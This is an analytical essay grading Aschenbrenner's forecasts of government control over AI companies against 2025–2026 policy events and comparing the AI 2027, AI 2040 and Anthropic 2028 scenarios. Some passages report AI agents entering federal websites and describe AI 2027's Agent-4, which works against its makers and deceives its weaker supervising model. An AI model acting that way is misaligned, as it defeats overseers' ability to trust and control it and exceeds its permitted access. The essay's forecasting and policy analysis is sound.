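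Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger public stake, half of each large AI company, to be acquired through a tax paid in stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A 50% stake would let the government block any decision that needed a shareholder majority, so this would be partial nationalization. Lichtenberg also reports that Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that the AI companies will end up nationalized.

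Adam Thierer argued against public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that a government with shares in some companies would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He also thought that ordinary taxes and general regulations could deal with most worries about AI. His argument is strongest against Sanders's half share, or against a stake in only one or two companies, which would give officials a financial reason to favour those companies. It is weaker against an equal, non-voting 5% stake in every leading company.

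Writers use "soft nationalization" in two different senses. Thierer applies it to equity stakes and profit sharing, whereas Cheng and Katzke used it in 2024 for government control without ownership. A 5% stake with no board seat therefore fits Thierer's definition but barely counts under Cheng and Katzke's. The June export controls, which involved no ownership, are a good example of what Cheng and Katzke meant.

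Thierer says the usual reasons for wanting public control are safety, security, jobs and sharing the wealth. Most of the proposals for stakes are based on the last two. Aschenbrenner's main reason, that only the state could keep the companies' secrets from Chinese spies, played little part in them. If Trump takes a stake, that will be weak evidence that Aschenbrenner understood why governments intervene.

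### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Pressure for stronger rules grew over the summer as AI agents, models that act on their own for long periods, got into outside computer systems. In September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had entered federal government websites. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

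Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also covers protection against models getting into systems they were not meant to enter. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

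Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with the companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

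On December 3 the Trump administration agreed with company leaders on dates for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and they face January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the six companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed a deadline would be breaking a public promise to the president but not the law.

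### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Hashim and Irwin expected none of the newer proposals to pass that year (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The proposals ranged from an "emergency switch" for shutting down models to Sanders's outright ban on superintelligence.

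Three serious proposals were pending in December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
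| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; power to block releases, limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight; liability for what models do to third parties |

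The FRONTIER Act had changed considerably since July, when Trahan introduced it with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The July version set requirements, including audits and incident reports, that depended on the developer's size, and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three proposals.

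The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over companies' internal work. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. This matters for scenarios in which a company speeds up its research with unreleased models, because neither the June export controls nor a licence for public release gives the state much control over them. The regulator could also cap how fast a developer's models improve, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

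Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, but the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, its main provisions would apply from September 2028, close to the end of the period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has said again that he opposes AI regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

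MONITOR may be easier to imagine in practice because Hashim and colleagues consider it a formal version of what the administration already does. Since June the government has had a say in some releases, but no published rule specifies which models it may hold back or for how long.

### Grading the prediction part by part

The events of the two years divide up like this:

| Kind of power | In force at some point in 2025 or 2026 | Proposed or threatened |
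|---|---|---|
| Ownership | None | Shares for a public fund; 5% of each leading company; Sanders's 50% |
| Direction through contracts | Pentagon agreements with four companies in 2025 and eight in 2026; research agreements under the Genesis Mission; the "supply chain risk" label | Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act |
| Control through regulation | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days | The three bills |

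The table omits Stargate because it is a private investment that the president supported. It also omits the June order and the September accord because a company could legally decline to follow either.

Aschenbrenner's claim that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27" has *held*. According to CyberScoop, Vance mocked AI safety rules in a speech in Europe in 2025. By the end of 2026, he sat on a task force on AI risks led by the head of the intelligence services, the government had pulled a commercial model over a security flaw, and members of Congress from both parties wanted power to block releases. The White House still sounded cheerful in public, so the verdict depends on weighing officials' actions more heavily than their remarks at the signing of the accord.

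Aschenbrenner also predicted that Pentagon officials would debate whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Advisers to Congress recommended one in 2024, and Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in describing Genesis, but neither was a debate inside the Pentagon. The prediction is *not yet due*, because Aschenbrenner gave it until the end of 2027.

| Part of The Project | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
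|---|---|---|
| The leading companies merge | At least six separate frontier developers; no government plan to combine them | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions | No such appropriation; Genesis order names no budget | Not yet due |
| Researchers move to secure sites | Models run on classified networks, but the companies still develop them in their own offices | Not yet due |
| Some form of government AGI project exists | None | Not yet due; the last date is the end of 2028 |

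### Is Washington on the way to The Project?

The best argument that Aschenbrenner's forecast is still on schedule starts from his own comparison with the atomic bomb. Roosevelt's uranium committee first met in October 1939, 26 months before the full effort began. If the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, is the equivalent of that committee, the same interval would put the start of the full effort in December 2028, just inside his deadline. An observer in late 1940 would have seen only a few small contracts and some worried scientists, and might reasonably have concluded that no large project was coming.

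On this view, what matters most is that the government has become used to intervening. In February it threatened to compel a company, in June it stopped a company's sales without a new law, and by autumn it had put an intelligence chief in charge of relations with the industry. Officials responding to the next serious incident would already know the companies, have experience testing their models, and know how much they can do with one letter.

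The counterargument is that these measures are meant to restrain AI, whereas The Project was supposed to build it. None of the three bills would have the government train a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act would put officials inside the companies and leave the researchers where they are, while Aschenbrenner pictured the researchers moving into a government project. The Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would be hard to combine with a crash programme to reach AGI first. Private investors are also paying for the data centres, and the Pentagon can buy from several companies with similar capabilities, so the government has little need to own any of them.

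Aschenbrenner's account of what would trigger The Project strengthens this second argument. One of the shocks he had in mind was an AI breaking into critical systems on its own. OpenAI's agents did something close to that when they entered federal websites, although the damage was evidently small. Trump said the companies could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them", and that he did not have to destroy the industry. The next day he signed the voluntary accord. A much worse incident could still produce a much bigger response, but so far the government has reacted to alarm by moving towards testing, audits and limits on sales, and the companies remain separate and privately owned.

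## What scenarios written in 2025 and 2026 changed

In April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates for how superhuman AI might arrive. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it, took comments from more than a hundred people, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. In the scenario, one American company keeps its lead, China steals its model, and the US government increases its control over the company but leaves it privately owned. That private ownership is the clearest difference from Aschenbrenner's essay.

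### OpenBrain's lead

*AI 2027* features a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its competitors 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had instead begun his 2021 story with four roughly level developers. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why one company would have pulled ahead since then.

The prediction that competitors would be 3 to 9 months behind the leader was wrong, as AI Futures, the group Kokotajlo founded, later conceded. Some competitors were within that range, but the closest was less than two months behind at the end of 2025.

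Later in the story, in July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that come close to the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, so OpenBrain's lead hasn't grown in calendar time. But OpenBrain now gets far more done in six months because AI does much of its research.

AI 2027 expresses how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

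| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | About 50 |

In early 2026, research runs at 1.5 times its ordinary speed, so a six-month lead is worth nine months of ordinary research. In the first half of 2027, OpenBrain spends two months at 3 times ordinary speed, three months at 4 times and one month at 10 times, or 28 months of ordinary research in total. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, 28 months of better methods are worth about 15 times as much computing power. OpenBrain therefore reaches the margin he predicted, 10 to 100 times, with a lead of only half a year. His prediction assumed that secrecy would keep rivals years behind.

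The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. The writers assume that about half of AI progress normally comes from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

### Can rivals stay close when AI does the research?

If two companies follow the same accelerating path and one starts two months later, it stays two months behind, but the difference between their models keeps growing. The lag grows only if the follower also progresses along that path more slowly. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer is slower because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain, the leading company, also doesn't release its best models from January 2027, so nobody else can use them for research.

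*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that real companies benefit from each other's advances. It predicts that methods will keep spreading through job changes, conversations at parties, publications and spying, as they did when OpenAI lost its early lead.

The story partly supports this objection. In May 2027, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The scenario treats this as a way for secrets to reach Beijing, but American competitors whose employees live with OpenBrain's staff would surely benefit first.

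Rivals could learn less from the leading company once AI makes most of the discoveries. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs make a week's progress every night by June 2027, and its researchers can barely follow it, so they would have less to tell a new employer. Only 200 of them know the full capabilities of the company's best model. These limits on what employees know are a better reason to expect a lasting lead than ordinary commercial secrecy, which protected OpenAI's reasoning method for only a few months.

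Someone evidently on the *AI 2027* team responded to the objection by saying he had already "updated against this aspect" of the scenario because the race had been closer than he realized. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI had stumbled and he expected "regression to the mean" to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

That argument depends on which years the mean includes, because most leads since GPT-4's have been short. A lead of a couple of months is also shorter than the 3 to 9 months in the scenario, so even this defence implies that the scenario's lead was too long.

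The correction matters less if the predicted multipliers on research speed prove accurate. A one-month lead equals six weeks of ordinary research at a multiplier of 1.5, and ten months at a multiplier of 10. A close race in 2026 could therefore still be followed by a large gap in ability, as long as rivals can't copy the leader's work faster than its AI produces it.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

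In February 2026 AI Futures graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated the pace of progress for each quantitative prediction relative to the scenario. Overall, that pace was about 65% of what the scenario predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. Averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one topic to make up nearly half of the average.

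At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 22 months from publication to the theft of OpenBrain's model would stretch to 34, moving the theft from February 2027 to about February 2028. AI Futures calculated that the period from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as expected. These are revised forecasts, so the original should still be judged by the dates it printed.

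OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The most important error for industry structure was in the forecast of how much AI speeds up research. The graders concluded that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start, and that by the end of 2025 it had reached only about the level they had assumed for early 2025. A commenter pointed out that the forecasts depend heavily on this number and that the data behind it are poor. One Anthropic document reported individual speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

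In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast if algorithms supply half of it. The estimates in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic imply that AI made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures have different baselines, and METR's covers only well-specified tasks. Still, AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic as much as in the scenario, or more. No large lead has followed, but the scenario's theory predicts only a small effect at these speeds.

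The writers have corrected the scenario's text several times. In July 2025 they added that their median date for an AI as good as the best human programmer was now a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median, and in December they replaced an incorrect graph. These corrections all concern dates. The February grading corrects OpenBrain's lead in one sentence, without giving a reason.

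### A Chinese effort short of chips

Aschenbrenner thought China might outbuild the United States. In *AI 2027*, China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. *AI 2027* attributes this to American export controls and a lack of support from Beijing. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American one, OpenBrain.

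The writers explained the six-month gap in a footnote. DeepSeek's R1 had come out only a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, but they thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for months before releasing o1. The forecast held, and in June 2026 CAISI put the best Chinese model six months behind.

The forecast about the Chinese state failed. In the story, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalize AI research. Companies immediately start sharing their methods, and over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By December 2026 the real companies were still competing, and two of the best had come from outside the established technology giants. Beijing could conceal shared research, but it would have trouble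 hiding the diversion of most of the country's new chips.

The theft, which is *not yet due*, follows Aschenbrenner more closely. Spies with an insider's credentials take roughly 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers in under two hours. Aschenbrenner had warned that a thief with the weights of such a model could catch up at once, but DeepCent never fully does. Six months after the theft, it is two months behind and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips to run the stolen model on the same scale.

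Distillation has no visible role in DeepCent's rise, and the scenario's security measures address only spies and intruders.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14, focuses on chips and distillation. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones because they get American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and American capabilities through distillation. If the US government stops both, it may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the first scenario for 2028, the United States has that lead and is extending it, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the second, the US government has failed to act and Chinese models are a few months behind.

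The paper's central argument is that a country with more chips can run more experiments and so develop better algorithms, and that AI that helps with research strengthens this effect. The theory behind OpenBrain's growing advantage is similar, but it applies to companies instead of countries. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

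Anthropic is a party to this competition, and a public warning about 2028 supports its lobbying. Still, its estimate that America currently leads by "at least several months" is cautious, and no higher than the government's tests suggest. Its self-interest shows more clearly in the scenarios it chose. The second, presented as the failure, describes roughly the gap that existed when Anthropic published the paper. In the introduction, China overtakes America, which doesn't happen in the full scenario.

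At Aschenbrenner's rate, Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months for the lead would mean 3.2 to 10 times as much computing power, so only the top of that range reaches the bottom of Aschenbrenner's. Chhabra's later estimate of 18 months without distillation is in the middle of Anthropic's range, but it also comes from Anthropic, so it is not independent support.

The forecast is conditional and not yet due. Anthropic could explain a six-month gap in 2028 by saying that the controls were too weak, so it would help to define now what would count as strong enough. The US government took one of the requested steps with its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. A gap still near six months in 2028 would count against Anthropic's theory if that rule stays in force, smuggling falls, and American companies block most distillation.

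### Open-weight models

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote that its leading companies are "a year or two ahead" of the best open-weight models, and that this was not a bold prediction because it was already true. But even the longest estimate of that gap for 2025 was about ten months. Alexander kept Aschenbrenner's assumption about open-weight models almost unchanged after DeepSeek had given good reason to doubt it.

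The lag in the story itself is closer to the evidence. In early 2026 an open-weight model matches Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025. A footnote implies about eight months between OpenBrain's main releases, so the lag is probably no longer than that. By then OpenBrain has a better private model, which might explain part of Alexander's longer figure.

Alexander used the long lag to argue that open-weight models would hardly matter. He thought that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year or two, the open-weight models available when the leading models passed human level would be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025, and so could not check what came next.

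A six-month lag would make the story more dangerous. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and outside testers find that it can give amateurs alarmingly good instructions once it is retrained on biological weapons data. The public is fairly safe only because the model stays on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to get round its safeguards. With a six-month lag, anyone could download an equally capable model by January 2028 and remove its safeguards. Alexander is right that this model still wouldn't match OpenBrain's superintelligence.

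He expected governments to press Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing weights once models became good at hacking. Anthropic thought in May 2026 that Chinese developers were already starting to keep their best models private. Alibaba has kept some models private, but Moonshot and Z.ai continued to release the weights of theirs.

### Oversight without ownership

In *AI 2027*, officials consider nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027. The president's advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract instead. After the Chinese theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and later everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance.

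The government gains a say over research only in October, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

*AI 2027* revised Aschenbrenner's assumption on the grounds that a government that believes private companies are winning the race has little desire to disrupt them. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team didn't expect full nationalization. He compared the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners, whose work the state watches closely because of what others could do with the product.

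He also expected hacking to alarm people before biological weapons did, and this has *held*. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he credited the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model that the Commerce Department took off the market in June 2026. The scenario resembles that fight only loosely. Its officials worry about a model that OpenBrain hasn't released, and they act through a contract. The real order applied to a product already on sale, and the Pentagon had contracts with several companies instead of one favourite. The scenario's Oversight Committee is *not yet due*.

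The story comes much closer to Aschenbrenner's merger in how the government treats OpenBrain's competitors. By August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the president uses the Act to shut down five competing projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. The government does not nationalise any company, but only one of the six projects remains.

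In Anthropic's 2028 scenarios, the American government restricts China's access to chips and models and helps American companies sell abroad, but it has no power over what those companies train or release. Four weeks after Anthropic published the scenarios, the Commerce Department's order stopped Anthropic's sales.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the *AI 2027* team's next large scenario, gives governments a bigger role. It describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents the plan as a recommendation, so it can't fail as a forecast. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the writers' individual estimates of the chance that their plan will happen range from 3% to 15%, and that they see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously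 weakened within ten years. He objects that they assume the political change the plan depends on.

A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked why the US government doesn't take over the companies. He argued that it would have the legal means and that voters dislike the companies enough to reward a candidate who promised to do it. He also doubted that the government could make a deal with China about such a dangerous technology and still leave it in private hands. The example of nuclear weapons supports his view, because governments own the finished weapons, but civilian nuclear power is a counterexample, since private companies run reactors under international inspection.

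The plan also reverses Aschenbrenner's position on secrecy. He wanted to keep AI training methods secret, whereas the plan would let outsiders see how companies train their models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, generally welcomes this "radical transparency" but has doubts about how it would work. If everyone could see the methods, secrecy would no longer give any company a lead, and computing power would matter more.

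### What changes if OpenBrain has equals

The name OpenBrain is a storytelling device, but some of the story's conclusions depend on the company's lead. The team seems to know this. The reply to *Thoughts on AI 2027* mentions that the team's tabletop exercises keep the companies separate. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project also published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a question that hardly arises if one AI is far ahead.

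The main safety warning in AI 2027 doesn't depend on one company being ahead, and neither did Cotra's. Agent-4 becomes untrustworthy because its training rewards success at tasks far more reliably than honesty, and several evenly matched companies could make the same mistake.

In AI 2027, the weaker Agent-3 has to supervise Agent-4, which knows how to look good to it. A rival's equally capable model might be better at noticing problems, as Cotra had tentatively suggested. But a company would have to show its most valuable research to a competitor's AI, or to officials who could run one.

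Theft gets easier when more companies have a model worth stealing. If a spy agency has a 10% chance of stealing from any one company and tries four independently, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). Guarding OpenBrain would help little if three other companies had equally good models and weaker security.

The argument about racing changed most. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee must decide in October 2027 whether to stop using Agent-4, and the main reason to continue is that the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, gave a similar reason in a 2025 interview when asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

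In the real industry of late 2026, the gaps between competitors are the reverse of those in the story. An American company's closest competitor is another American company, days or weeks behind, while China is about six months behind. A company that paused alone for three months would lose its place almost at once. If a law stopped all the American companies for three months, China would still be about three months behind when they resumed, assuming it kept its usual pace. A voluntary pause is therefore harder than in the story, but a compulsory national one is easier and doesn't require China's agreement. There would be less time for such a pause if China's best unpublished models are better than its public ones, or if AI has begun to speed up Chinese research.

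Anthropic warns that a close race with China would push companies to release models without proper safety work. This is plausible, but the same pressure exists between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a two-year lead over China would not relieve it. In its paper, Anthropic asks for chip controls, action against distillation and support for American exports, none of which would slow a race inside the United States.

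In *AI 2027*, the government is frightened partly because one private company is becoming too powerful. Several evenly matched companies would be less of a threat, and officials would find it much harder to justify giving all the chips to one of them.

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, avoids the problem by varying its assumption about industry structure. It plots the scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In one of them, "The Plateau", progress stalls by 2026, American investment dries up, and Europe builds on open models that run cheaply on local machines. That scenario has *failed* on its dates, but readers can compare all five to see which policies work only if one company is in charge.

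The table compares Aschenbrenner's assumptions with those of the two later forecasts. It leaves out *AI 2040* because that scenario is a recommendation.

| Assumption | *Situational Awareness* (2024) | *AI 2027* (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | What the later writers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leading companies | Two or three | One, with several American companies behind it | "A small number", all American, if Washington acts | *AI 2027* changed it silently; Anthropic roughly kept it |
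| Size of the leads between American companies | Growing, because of secret methods | 3 to 9 months, worth more as AI speeds up research | | *AI 2027* revised it and gave a reason for the growth, but not for the starting gap |
| Open-weight models | A couple of years behind | One matches a recent public model in early 2026; a year or two behind, according to Alexander | Chinese developers begin to keep their best models private | Alexander kept the long lag; Anthropic expected fewer releases |
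| China's position | Can match America by outbuilding it and stealing its methods | Six months behind in mid-2026; two months behind in August 2027, after a theft | 12 to 24 months behind in 2028 with tighter controls, a few months without | Both revised it and gave a reason, the shortage of chips |
| Role of government | The Project, with the leading companies merged | Joint oversight of a private company; power to move rivals' chips to it | Restricts China's access; no control over American companies | *AI 2027* revised it and gave a reason; Anthropic changed it silently |
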